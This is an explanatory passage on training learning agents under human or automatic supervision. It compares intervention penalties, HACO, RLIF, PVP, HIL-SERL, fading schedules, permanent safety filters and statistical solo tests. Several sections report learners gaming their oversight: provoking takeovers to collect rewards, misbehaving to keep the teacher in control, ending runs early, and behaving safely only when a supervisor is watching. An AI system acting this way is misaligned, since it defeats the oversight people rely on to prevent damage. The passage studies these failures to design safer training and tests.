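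Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the learner will find the policy that earns the most reward without interventions. If the reward leaves out the damage, that policy may be dangerous. In the simulation experiment, Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw and would have succeeded as soon as the supervisor left. But a learner that ignores the teacher doesn't change its proposals to get past it, so the blocked proposals give engineers a good idea of what the learner would do alone.

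### Penalising the intervention

The table shows the value a learner assigns to the short path if it counts the full result of each run, including any rescue. The safe path is worth 8 in every case.

| How a rescue enters training | Apparent value of the short path | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, run continues | 10 | Short |
| Penalty of 5, run continues | 9 | Short |
| Penalty of 20, run continues | 6 | Safe |
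| Penalty of 110, run continues | −12 | Safe |
| No penalty, record ends | 8 | Neither |
| Penalty of 20, record ends | 4 | Safe |
| Penalty of 100, record ends | −12 | Safe |

A penalty of 20 happens to work here, but it would fail if the fatal moves were rarer. If they occurred in one run in 50, the short path would be worth 7.8, slightly less than the safe path. With a penalty of 20, the learner would value it at 9.6. Only a penalty of 110, which cancels the 10 points and adds the loss of 100, gives the right value at every frequency.

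False alarms create the opposite problem. Suppose the learner has mastered the short path, so the path really is worth 10, but an overcautious teacher still stops the learner on a fifth of its runs. With a penalty of 110, the path again appears to be worth −12, and the learner avoids it. If a Blocker's false alarms cluster around the only doorway, the room robot will learn to stay away from the door. Setting the penalty to the teacher's estimate of the damage it prevented, instead of a fixed amount, would reduce this problem, but only if the estimate is good.

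Driving experiments have produced both kinds of failure. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) describes HACO, a method in which a person sits at a steering wheel and takes over a simulated car when it gets into trouble. The learner receives no reward for driving. It learns to give high values to the person's actions and low values to the actions they replaced.

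When takeovers carried no penalty, the learner drove for the edge of the road, which forced the person to take over and supply high-value actions. Tested alone, it completed none of its drives. With a constant penalty for each takeover, the learner didn't move from its starting point, and again completed none. Li and colleagues attribute this second failure to the person's reaction time. By the time someone takes over, the car may already be correcting its mistake, so the penalty falls on the correction.

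HACO therefore makes the penalty depend on how far the two actions differ:

$$C=1-\frac{a_{\text{learner}}\cdot a_{\text{human}}}{\lVert a_{\text{learner}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{human}}\rVert}$$

Each action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. The penalty is 0 if the learner's action and the person's point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions, and it applies only to the first step of a takeover. A learner that is already braking when the person brakes receives almost no penalty.

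With this penalty, the learner completed 83% of its test drives in new scenes after 30,000 steps of training, which took about 50 minutes. A human was in control for about 8,300 of those steps. SAC, the standard algorithm without a teacher, took a million steps to reach 82%. HACO's learner crashed about 30 times during training, compared with nearly 2,800 times for SAC. But when it drove on its own after training, it was no safer than SAC, with 0.79 collisions per test drive against 0.73 for SAC and 0.16 for a human driver.

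The version with no penalty and the version with a constant penalty each had only one run, so their scores are rough, but their behaviour is unlikely to be noise.

A penalty can also teach the learner to behave well only when someone is watching. Leike and colleagues built a grid to test for this, in which the learner loses points for crossing one square only if a supervisor is present. The learner can see whether the supervisor is there, so it has an incentive to cross the square when the supervisor is absent.

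### Learning only from when the teacher steps in

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use interventions as the only source of reward. The action just before a takeover earns −1 and everything else earns 0. They reason that people often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has picked the right moment to intervene, but learning to avoid the situation would help the car more than copying the braking.

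The simulation experiments used teachers that were bad at the task but good at judging when to step in. A separate value function, with some random error, triggered a takeover when the teacher's action was enough of an improvement. Scores in the table are scaled so that 100 is the level of a reference expert. The comparison is HG-DAgger, an imitation method that copies human takeovers.

| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF, informed timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
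|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With well-timed interventions, the learner far outperformed its teacher. With random timing, most of the benefit disappeared in two of the three tasks. The benefit also shrank when a less accurate value function determined the timing. RLIF therefore needs a teacher that can judge when to intervene, even if it has little skill at the task itself.

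A person then used a 3D mouse to supervise a real robot arm. In about 20 minutes, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth and succeeded 95% of the time.

RLIF would correctly choose the safe path, which gets a reward of 0 per run, over the short path, which gets −0.2, but standing still also gets 0. The teachers in these experiments stepped in whenever the learner was doing badly, including when it did nothing useful. A teacher that intervenes only to prevent damage never steps in when the robot stands still, so the learner then also needs a reward for doing its task.

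### Ending the episode

Ending the training record at the moment of rescue stops the learner from collecting the 10 points the teacher earned for it. In the two-path example, this alone reduces the short path to 8 points, the same as the safe path, so any penalty for being rescued makes the safe path the better choice. SAILR's substitute problem both ends the record at the rescue and applies a penalty.

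Li and colleagues object that nobody can end and reset a real drive instantly, but in SAILR only the training record has to end.

Ending a run early can also improve the learner's score. Suppose the room robot hasn't found the door yet and loses a point per move for up to 300 moves. If it heads for the stairs and the teacher stops it after five moves, it loses only five points plus the penalty. Unless the penalty is at least 295, the robot scores higher by heading for the stairs and may learn to do so, much as the StarCraft soldier learned to die quickly. Engineers can prevent this by making sure that no run can score worse than one that ends in a rescue.

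### Copying the teacher's action

The learner can learn from a penalty that something went wrong, and from copying the teacher's action what it should have done, but neither method teaches it both. If the learner copies the rescue perfectly, it stops making the fatal move, and the short path really is worth 10.

The copy has to be very good, however. The short path beats the safe one only if the learner makes the fatal move on fewer than 2 runs in 110, or about 1.8%. Halving the original 20% rate would still leave the short path worth −1. And if the teacher's action is to brake, a perfect copy will stop at the edge of the stairs and stay there. Li and colleagues saw a mild form of this in a car that people usually rescued by slowing it down. After training, the car drove slowly and gave way too often.

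Proxy value propagation (PVP), described in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025), assigns a value of +1 to the teacher's action and −1 to the action it overrode. An update like that of Q-learning, with all rewards set to zero, then carries these values back to the steps that led to the intervention.

Peng and colleagues fix the values directly instead of giving rewards of +1 and −1, because an overridden action never happens and so leads to no next state from which to calculate its value. With rewards, only the +1 for the teacher's actions would remain. When they tried rewards, the learner misbehaved constantly because doing so kept the teacher in control.

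In MetaDrive, the driving simulator used for HACO, PVP's learner completed 86% of its test drives after 40,000 training steps, of which a person controlled 14,600. Without the backward spread of values, the completion rate fell to 22%. In CARLA, another driving simulator, the learner trained for about 30 minutes and succeeded on 73% of its drives, compared with 60% for the best rival method. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, it learned to drive a route in 16 minutes with 1,200 steps of human control. These figures come from the best version saved during each training run, so they somewhat overstate the learner's typical performance.

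PVP's values could still lead the learner to choose the wrong path. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step before a rescue gets a value of 0.9, while steps on a path where the teacher never intervenes stay near 0. The learner would therefore prefer the short path, where the teacher has shown it what to do. That path is safe only if the learner has learned the correction almost perfectly. Driving without the teacher, PVP's learner averaged 0.90 collisions per test drive in MetaDrive.

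### Treating the intervention as a preference

An intervention also shows that the teacher prefers one action to another. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), from the same group as AIM and PVP, uses this preference in a newer method, tested mainly on simulated driving. A program predicts the car's path over the next second if it continues with its current action, and draws it on the screen. If the path ends in a crash, the person takes over.

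The program then adds several comparisons to the training data, assuming that the person would prefer their own action to the learner's in the current state and in the next few predicted states. Training makes the preferred action more likely than the rejected one in all of these states, so the learner also learns about states that the intervention kept it from reaching.

The assumption that a preference also holds at later predicted steps becomes less reliable further ahead. Steering left may avoid the car in front now but hit the barrier a second later. In MetaDrive, learning was fastest when the program applied each preference to four of the ten predicted steps.

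After 10,000 steps and 12 minutes of training with a person supervising, the learner completed 76% of its test drives. The person controlled 2,900 of those steps. With the same number of steps, PVP reached 46% and HACO 11%. When a trained driving program replaced the person, the learner completed 81% of its test drives. The completion rate fell to 42% if the learner only copied the teacher's actions, and to 4% if it used only the preferences.

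Scores for the same method vary widely between studies. HACO reached 83% in its own study, where people used a steering wheel, but only 14% after 40,000 steps in the PVP study, where they used a keyboard. Most of these experiments involved few people and few repetitions, so the controls and the person using them may matter as much as the algorithm.

Preferences also don't record how much worse the rejected action was, which is a weakness when the aim is to prevent damage. A fatal move and a clumsy turn produce the same kind of comparison. The learner learns which action to take at each point but can't tell that the short path as a whole isn't worth the risk. Cai and colleagues also assume that the teacher always knows the best action, and they haven't tried the method on a physical robot.

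### Combining takeovers with a real reward

HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms, keeps the task reward and treats human takeovers as extra experience. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which also appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2025. A classifier uses camera images to give a reward only when the task is complete. The learner starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and a person uses a 3D mouse to correct it during training.

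When a person takes over, the software credits the action that was executed, not the one the learner proposed. It saves the person's corrections in two stores, one holding the demonstrations and the other the learner's own experience, and draws equally from both. The learner receives no penalty for a takeover. Because it maximises the task reward instead of copying the person, it can improve on their corrections.

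The tasks included inserting memory cards into a motherboard, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Trained arms succeeded in all 100 test attempts at nearly every task. Most tasks required one to two and a half hours of training, while the timing belt required six. Arms trained mainly by copying, with the same amount of human correction on most tasks, had an average success rate of about 50% and took nearly twice as long per attempt.

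Corrections mattered most on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the car dashboard task. The system still reached 100% at flipping an object in a pan, where it was difficult to intervene. The researchers used only demonstrations for another fast task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, because correcting the arm in real time was impractical.

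The share of steps under human control fell to zero during training, and the arms worked without human help in the final tests, so they had not become dependent on their teacher for these tasks. But the researchers measured success and speed, not how much damage the person prevented, and a controller that limited the arms' movements also protected the equipment.

They do warn that if the person repeatedly takes over for a long time and finishes the task, the learner overestimates the value of the situations that led to the takeover, and training can become unstable. This is the same problem as the rescue that carries no penalty and still earns the learner a reward of 10. Short corrections leave the learner to finish the task and find out whether it can. HACO also did better with short, frequent takeovers than with long, rare ones, which lowered its success rate from 83% to 40% in a single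 run. This creates a conflict for a teacher with a limited number of interventions, because long interventions make better use of the budget.

Researchers are now applying the same idea to larger robot models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several systems that use human corrections to fine-tune vision-language-action models. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares its method with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five real tasks and also tests the final policies without human help.

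The room robot's engineers can try a different penalty or way of assigning credit after training starts, without asking the teacher to repeat the work, if they log the intended action, the executed action, the reason for each intervention and the teacher's estimate of the risk.

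## Reducing the help and testing the learner alone

Suppose the room robot has gone a week without an intervention, and the engineers are deciding whether to remove its teacher. The robot may have learned to keep away from the stairs. It may also have spent the week at the other end of the room, or made a few dangerous moves that the teacher missed and that happened to cause no damage. The intervention log would look the same in all three cases, so the engineers need other evidence that the robot is safe alone.

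### A proof that a learner can ask less and less

Plaut and colleagues set two requirements in their proof, which covers irreparable errors like the one in the Heaven or Hell problem. The learner's average reward must approach its mentor's, and the share of time steps on which it asks for help must approach zero. The learner is compared with a mentor who starts in the same place and then acts independently, so a robot that falls down the stairs on its first move is penalised for every time step it spends at the bottom.

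The main assumption is that knowledge carries over between similar states:

$$\big|\text{risk}(s,\pi^m(s))-\text{risk}(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Here $\pi^m(s)$ is the action the mentor would take in state $s$. If the robot in state $s$ copies what the mentor would do in a nearby state $s'$, the risk differs from that of the mentor's own choice in $s$ by at most $L$ times the distance between the two states. $L$ has to be large near a stairwell. If the mentor drives south when it is one square from the edge, copying that move at the edge is fatal, so $L$ must be at least 1 per square.

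The mentor must also answer whenever the learner asks, and the learner has to wait for the answer before it acts. The mentor does not have to be perfect, but the learner is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor.

The learner has a default policy, which it trains on the mentor's answers. At each step it does the following:

1. It works out which action the default policy proposes.
2. It finds the nearest state in which it once asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
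3. If that state is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, it asks, and does what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also puts a question to the mentor at random now and then, to keep training the default policy.

The proof shows that a wrong proposal in a familiar state adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk, because the mentor chose the same action in a state within distance $\varepsilon$. The total extra risk is at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of such proposals. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes each mistake less serious but makes more states count as unfamiliar. Asking more random questions reduces the number of mistakes but takes up more of the mentor's time.

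Suppose the robot's state is its position on the floor, measured in room widths, and it will make a million moves. The recommended settings are $\varepsilon=0.01$ and about 100,000 random questions. The robot gets feedback on one move in ten, so it makes roughly ten times as many wrong proposals as it would with feedback on every move. The extra risk is proportional to $0.01\times10=0.1$. For a trillion moves, the settings are $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and ten billion questions, or one move in a hundred, and the product falls to $0.0001\times100=0.01$. As runs get longer, both the total extra risk and the share of moves with a question shrink towards zero.

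The last step derives high reward from low risk. The learner can earn less reward than the mentor by reaching worse states or by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues show that the total shortfall from both is at most $T+1$ times the bound on extra risk, where $T$ is the number of steps. Since that bound shrinks as $T$ grows, the average shortfall per step shrinks too.

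### What the guarantee costs

If the state has $n$ dimensions, the bound on the share of steps on which the learner asks a question falls only as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table ignores constant factors.

| Dimensions of the state | Share of a million steps with a question | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 4 | 25% | $10^{20}$ |
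| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

At one move per second, a robot that knows only its position would need about 32,000 years to get down to asking for help on 1% of its moves. It would take longer with more dimensions. Adding speed and heading makes four, and a camera image has thousands. The bound on extra risk shrinks just as slowly and also contains a logarithm, which is already about 14 at a million steps, so it guarantees very little over any practical period. These are worst-case bounds, and a real learner might ask far less. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the learner now has to cover the whole space by asking.

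The learner must also measure distances between states perfectly, which the room robot can't do on the wet floor. Even if the theorem applies, the rate of questions can fall without ever reaching zero, so somebody has to stay available to answer.

Plaut and colleagues compare their result with two earlier lines of work. Kosoy (2019) assumed a finite number of states, so a learner with enough time can ask about every one, and the bound on lost reward grows in proportion to the number of states. But Kosoy's learner can outdo its mentor, approaching the best possible reward as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of picking the best one. The learner has to keep updating its beliefs about which world it is in, which is feasible only for a limited set of candidate worlds. Plaut and colleagues place Cohen and Hutter (2020) among the methods that mainly address safety.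 When such methods guarantee reward at all, the guarantee uses the lenient scoring that ignores what the learner has already lost.

SAILR's guarantee limits the risk after the teacher has gone, which is closer to what the room robot's engineers want, but it holds only if the learner is nearly optimal and the risk estimates are very accurate. So in practice, engineers withdraw the teacher by rule of thumb and test the learner alone.

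### Fading the teacher out

The teacher can attend every trip at first and then a steadily smaller share. This schedule is reasonable for giving advice, but it can allow expensive damage when the teacher is there to prevent falls. Suppose the robot would fall on 1% of its trips without the teacher, and the teacher's attendance drops evenly from 100% to zero over 1,000 trips. The teacher then misses half the trips, and the robot falls about five times. The schedule is safe only if the robot improves faster than the teacher withdraws, which can't be ensured by fixing the schedule in advance.

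Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, compared steadily reducing the teacher's share of control with a schedule that depends on what the learner does. They first trained a guide in a controlled setting to move around widely without causing harm, with no other task. The guide then taught a new learner to reach target positions in a simulated space with hazards. Under the second schedule, the learner chose the actions until its first unsafe step, and the guide then took over for the rest of the episode.

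The steady fade failed to keep training safe in the two harder of the three tasks, while the second schedule stayed within the safety limit in all three, over ten runs each. But that limit allowed a few unsafe steps per episode. A guide that takes over after the first unsafe step is useful when that step is driving through a marked zone, but it would be too late to prevent a fall down a stairwell. The room robot would have to hand control to its guide at a warning, such as coming within braking distance of the edge.

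The same study shows that a learner can be safe with its teacher but unsafe without it. In EGPO, one of the comparison methods, an expert takes over whenever it disagrees with the learner. The expert had been trained on the actual task, which the guide had not, and it kept training safe throughout. Yet its learner was not safe when tested alone, while the guide's learner was. Yang and colleagues attribute the guide's result to an extra reward for choosing actions the guide would be likely to choose. The weight on this reward, and so the guide's influence, rises while the learner's own behaviour is over the safety limit and falls once it is under. Fixed or steadily shrinking weights were just as safe, but the learner took longer to become good at the task.

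In another experiment, the guide did all the driving while the learner trained on the results. Nothing unsafe happened, but the learner never found a policy that was both safe and good, because it needed some experience of its own driving.

### How too much advice does harm

In *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana measured the harm from too much advice. Their learner had to cross a small grid with pits within 50 moves, and could ask a teacher that always knew the shortest path. A learner that asked at every step until its advice ran out did reasonably well with 5,000 pieces of advice over 100,000 steps. With 50,000, its performance collapsed because it had spent half its training following the teacher and had collected too little experience of its own.

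Learners that asked selectively did much better in the grid, but selectivity did not fully solve the problem. In Asterix, a simplified Atari game, raising the advice budget from 50,000 to 250,000 lowered the average score over the whole of training by about a quarter, both for the learner that asked at every step and for the proposed method. The final scores barely changed, so the excess advice mostly slowed learning.

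A teacher that steps in only to prevent damage is unlikely to do this kind of harm, because it acts so rarely. But a teacher that raises many false alarms might, because it also leaves the learner with little practice of its own.

The researchers also let the learner train alone for 25,000 steps before the teacher became available, a test that matters if a teacher may have to come back. By then, learners that asked for advice when they were uncertain, or when a state was new to them, had settled on a poor policy. They were no longer uncertain and no state seemed new, so they did not ask the teacher for advice.

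The proposed method estimates whether the *advice* would be new. It uses two neural networks that start with different random settings, and trains the second to match the first only on states where the learner has received advice. The learner is more likely to ask for advice in states where the networks' outputs still differ, because it has received little advice there. This learner did make use of the teacher that arrived late.

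Requests for advice therefore fall for different reasons in each design, and the fall isn't evidence that either learner is safe alone. The uncertain learner asks less as it becomes more confident, even if it is wrong. Once the teacher has given advice on the situations it meets, the advice-novelty learner also asks less, whether or not it has learned from that advice.

### Reusing past advice after the teacher has gone

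A program can make the loss of the teacher's help less abrupt by imitating the teacher. In *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, the same three researchers gave learners in five Atari games 25,000 pieces of advice, enough for 0.5% of the training steps. A separate network learned to predict the teacher's action and to estimate its own uncertainty. When its uncertainty was low, the learner could follow the prediction without using up any advice. The learner could reuse advice in this way in half of the episodes at first, and that share fell to a tenth between steps 500,000 and 2 million.

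In Freeway, this let the learner reuse the 25,000 pieces of advice nearly 900,000 times. The predictions matched what the teacher would have done 95% of the time there, but only about 75% in Enduro and Seaquest. An imitation that is wrong one time in four may still speed up learning, but it would be too unreliable to prevent damage such as a fall down a stairwell.

The gains were clearest in Q\*bert, where learners with the full method finished with about 3,800 points, learners without a teacher with 3,200, and learners that took all their advice at the start and never reused it with 2,300. The researchers switched advice off when testing every learner, so the scores measure what each could do alone. Spreading the reuse over more of the training period helped more than any other change they made, but they leave open which schedule is best.

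Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve on the 2021 method by letting the learner's uncertainty determine when it asked for advice. Over ten runs per game, they found no significant difference between the two methods. They note that reuse in both levels off at a tenth of episodes, and suggest letting it fall to zero so that the learner eventually relies on neither the teacher nor the imitation.

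More recent work gives a reason to reduce the help. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, stored each piece of advice with a compressed description of the last 16 states and reused it whenever a new situation looked similar enough. Matching exact states is impractical in a rich environment. A simulated four-legged walker never reused its advice when it had to wait for the same state to recur, but reused it more than 119,000 times with the compressed descriptions. Reusing advice sped up early learning in all four tasks. In tasks with continuous actions, it could later do harm, because the program averaged old advice that no longer suited what the learner was doing. With a looser standard of similarity, the walker learned faster at first but failed to settle on a good policy.

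The same paper contains what looks like a case of dependence, although Liang and Cruz don't describe it as one. They trained a walker that could not sense its own forward and sideways speed, with advice from a teacher that could. With the advice, the walker averaged about 2,500 points per episode during training. Without it, the finished walker averaged about 1,400 in a separate evaluation. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but turning off random exploration for the evaluation would normally have raised the score. A likely explanation is that the advice gave the walker information about its speed that it couldn't get any other way. If so, no schedule for fading the advice can fix the problem. Similarly, if the room robot's supervisor has been steering it around wet patches that it can't detect, the robot will need a sensor for wet floors before the supervisor can be removed.

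### Letting the learner choose its teacher

When the original teacher leaves, the learner may have some choice about which of several others to consult. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025), learners in a grid world could choose among five teachers. All five had trained to reach the same square, but with different rewards for getting there. The learners chose the teacher trained with the smallest reward (5 points) 93% of the time and the one trained with the largest (100 points) 1.5% of the time.

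Mesto and Cruz call this a conservative bias and suggest that it could act as a natural safeguard. The evidence for that is thin, because the grid contained nothing dangerous and the "conservative" teacher was therefore no safer than the rest. The paper's explanation for the bias is that the learner always picked the teacher with the highest total reward so far. Early in training, when most attempts fail, a teacher with small penalties for each step comes out ahead, gets picked again and adds to its lead. This explanation doesn't quite fit, because the learners largely passed over another teacher with a step penalty one-fifth the size and a larger reward for success. The result does show that an early accident of scoring can decide which teacher a learner listens to throughout training. Engineers, rather than the learner, should therefore choose the teacher that guards against damage.

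In a second experiment, the target moved every ten episodes. The success rate was 85% with a teacher who was always available and always right, 52% when availability and accuracy were both 60%, and 18% when both were 20%, the same as with no teacher. Wrong advice in this study was always the worst possible move, which is harsher than most real mistakes. Fading relies on the learner eventually having learned what it needs, which may never happen if, for example, the furniture moves every week.

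### Whether the safeguard should ever leave

Researchers disagree about whether a learner should aim to do without its safeguard. Yang and colleagues want the learner to end up safe on its own, as do Wagener and colleagues with SAILR. A human teacher is expensive and can't supervise indefinitely. A supervising program can fail, or the robot may move to a building that the program's model doesn't cover, and a learner that has always relied on rescue then can't keep itself safe.

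Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) do the opposite in *Turning Safety into Competence* and keep the safeguard permanently. Their robots play a touchdown game on a field about five metres long, and a robot loses at once if it falls over, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first train a safety filter by having it play against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. They then train a second policy to win with the filter on, and they leave the filter on in real matches.

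They argue that a single policy trained both to win and to stay safe tends to become either timid or reckless, and an opponent can exploit either. They also prove that a perfect filter leaves every safe strategy available, because it changes only unsafe actions. If two players are each playing their best with filters on, neither could do better by switching to another safe strategy. The proof doesn't cover the errors that a learned filter makes.

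In their most useful experiment, they added the filter to policies trained without it. The table gives results for a simulated game in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter added later | Games without a violation, no filter | Games without a violation, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68% | 46% | 70% | 69% |
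| Penalty for violations | 51% | 42% | 69% | 77% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63% | 50% | 68% | 76% |
| Constrained updates (CPO) | 22% | 31% | 47% | 71% |

The policy that had trained with the filter won 78% of its games and avoided violations in 88%. When the filter was added to other policies only for matches, they kept proposing actions it had to correct, and three of the four won less often as a result. For the first method, adding the filter didn't improve safety. In a second game, where both robots attack, adding the filter improved safety for every method and changed the win rate by at most about seven percentage points.

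On a real robot facing a human opponent, the policy with the permanent filter achieved its goal in seven of ten trials as attacker and seven of ten as defender. It committed violations in two trials as attacker and one as defender. This was the best overall record of the five methods, but the three violations show that a permanent filter does not guarantee safety either.

Wu and colleagues report no test of their policy without the filter, which braked or steadied the robot whenever it came close to danger. They noticed that the policy learned feints and sudden turns earlier than the others did, and they attribute this to the filter. If the policy learned to turn hard because the filter would steady the robot, the robot may well fall over without it.

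If a filter runs on the robot's own computer, it seems better to keep it permanently. It takes few resources to run, and a learner that continues to train can forget what it once avoided, as the one in Pong did. Engineers should still want the learner to be safe without the filter. Suppose the filter misses 1% of dangerous moves. If the robot proposes one such move on 1% of its trips, it will fall about once in 10,000 trips. If it has come to rely on the filter and proposes one on half its trips, it will fall about once in 200. These figures assume that the filter's misses are unrelated to the robot's habits. The real risk is probably higher, because the dangerous moves that survive training with a filter are likely to be the ones it doesn't recognise.

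A human supervisor is different because most of these schemes aim to let that person leave. Tests have to show that the robot and any remaining software are safe together, and that the robot itself contributes more than a negligible share of that safety.

### Counting attempts while the teacher still blocks

The easiest test uses the log the engineers already have. While the teacher is still blocking damaging actions, they count how often the robot proposes one, with random exploration switched off so that they measure what it has learned. Counting falls would not measure this, because a good teacher prevents them all whatever the robot proposes.

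The count of interventions is affected by the teacher's errors, since it includes false alarms and omits dangers the teacher can't recognise. It also doesn't show what would have happened without the teacher. When a robot is stopped at the edge, it continues from a safe square, so nobody learns how it would have handled the slide that was about to start. Logged interventions can show that a robot isn't ready to be left alone, but it may still be unready if the log is empty.

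### Solo trials where failure is harmless

The next test is to remove the teacher somewhere the robot can fail safely, such as a simulator or the boarded-over stairwell. The robot's downward-facing sensor reads the boards as solid floor, so driving across them would not be a mistake. The engineers can fix this by having the software feed the robot the readings of an open drop whenever it reaches the boards.

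Suppose it then makes 300 trips alone without once driving onto the boards. If its true rate of falling is $p$ per trip, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.01$$

With 95% confidence, 300 trips without a fall rule out only fall rates above about 1%. At 20 trips a day, a robot with a 1% fall rate falls down the stairs once every five days on average. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trips without a fall, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trips, and below 0.01% about 30,000. A single fall in the 300 trips raises the limit to about 1.6%.

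The calculation holds only if the trips resemble those the robot will make in service. Three hundred runs from the same starting square in the same light provide much less evidence than 300 trips under varied conditions. Trips that start near the stairs provide more information per hour, but they measure only how the robot behaves there, so the engineers must also estimate how often it will reach the stairs in service.

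It also assumes the engineers fixed the number of trips in advance and tested only one version of the robot. A robot with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the engineers retrain after each failure and test 20 versions that are all equally bad, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. A sound stopping rule therefore sets the acceptable rate and the number of trips before the first trial, and requires fresh trials of the version that goes into service. Further training produces a policy that hasn't been tested, so the engineers should either freeze the policy when the teacher leaves or keep the teacher for as long as learning continues.

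### Varying the teacher's presence

To find out whether the robot depends on its teacher, the engineers have to compare its behaviour with and without the teacher under otherwise identical conditions, because neither test alone shows this. They could send the robot past the boarded stairwell 600 times, tossing a coin before each trip to decide whether the teacher is active. If the robot heads for the drop on 3 of about 300 trips with the teacher and on 15 of about 300 without, the difference is too large to put down to chance, and the robot behaves better with help.

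Before the robot can work alone, the engineers need its fatal proposals to be rare, as well as equally common with and without the teacher. A robot that proposes a fatal move on a fifth of its trips in both conditions behaves consistently, but it survives only because someone stops it.

If the counts differ, the robot may have learned to recognise the supervisor standing in the room, or it may be getting into trouble because nobody has corrected its earlier moves. The engineers can tell which by having the supervisor stand in the usual place and do nothing on some trips, and by running the blocking software in an empty room on others. If the robot misbehaves only when the room is empty, it has learned when someone is watching, and its clean record under supervision is weak evidence of what it will do alone. If it goes wrong whenever the corrections stop, it needs more practice at recovering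 from its own mistakes. The teacher can provide this by waiting longer to step in on the boards, while still stopping the robot early at the real stairs.

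## Comparing cost and coverage with constant oversight

Until the room robot passes those tests, someone or something has to keep overseeing it. A person can watch, approve or choose every action. To save that person's time, the engineers can have a program check every action, or have the robot request help when it predicts that it needs it.

| Arrangement | Human time | Delay for the learner | Expected coverage | Typical failure | Risk of dependence |
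|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching every action | All of training | None, unless the task has to slow down for the person | High for visible, slow dangers while the person stays alert | The stop comes too late | Moderate, and higher if rescues carry no penalty |
| Approving every action | The most, at several seconds per action | A wait before every action | High in principle, low once approval becomes a habit | The person says yes without looking | Moderate, for the same reason |
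| Choosing every action | All of training | None | As good as the person's own driving | The learner gets no practice | High |
| Automatic check on every action | Little, once someone has built and tested it | Milliseconds to several seconds | Good for dangers like those in its tests | An unfamiliar danger or an unstated rule | Moderate, but the check can stay for good |
| Help only on request | Only when the learner calls | A wait for each answer | Limited to dangers the learner recognises | The learner doesn't ask, or many learners ask at once | Low in familiar situations, high where it always asks |

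Having the teacher choose every action is a good way to collect demonstrations, but a learner that never acts can't learn from its own mistakes. The choice is usually among the other four options.

### What each arrangement costs

Suppose a learner proposes 100,000 actions, 50 of which would cause damage. The miss rates here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 50 of them damaging. A person who approves every action at 5 seconds each needs 139 hours. A person who only watches needs 22 hours at 0.8 seconds per action, the pace of the person in the Pong study. If the watcher misses 2% of the damaging actions, one gets through. The engineers could instead have a program flag 2% of all actions and ask a person to review only those. At 5 seconds each, the 2,000 reviews take 2.8 hours. If the program and the reviewer together miss 10% of the damaging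 actions, five get through.

Flagging therefore saves 19.4 hours and lets through four more damaging actions. It is the cheaper choice only if

$$D<\frac{H_w-H_f}{N\,(m_f-m_w)}=\frac{22.2-2.8}{50\times(0.10-0.02)}\approx4.9\text{ hours}$$

where $D$ is the cost of one damaging action in hours of labour, $H_w$ and $H_f$ are the hours spent on watching and flagging, $m_w$ and $m_f$ are their miss rates, and $N$ is the number of damaging actions the learner attempts. A scuffed wall probably costs less than five hours of work, and a wrecked robot costs far more.

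The answer depends heavily on the two miss rates.

| Watching misses | Flagging misses | Damage let through, watching | Damage let through, flagging | Flagging is cheaper if one damaging action costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1 | 2.5 | 13 hours |
| 2% | 10% | 1 | 5 | 4.9 hours |
| 2% | 20% | 1 | 10 | 2.2 hours |
| 10% | 10% | 5 | 5 | Any amount |
| 30% | 10% | 15 | 5 | Any amount |

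In the last two rows, the watcher misses at least as much as the flagging system, so constant watching takes more of the supervisor's time without preventing more damage.

Approval is hard to justify on these figures. Even if it caught every damaging action, it would prevent only one more than watching and take 117 more hours, so it is worth using only if that one action would do more harm than the loss of 117 hours.

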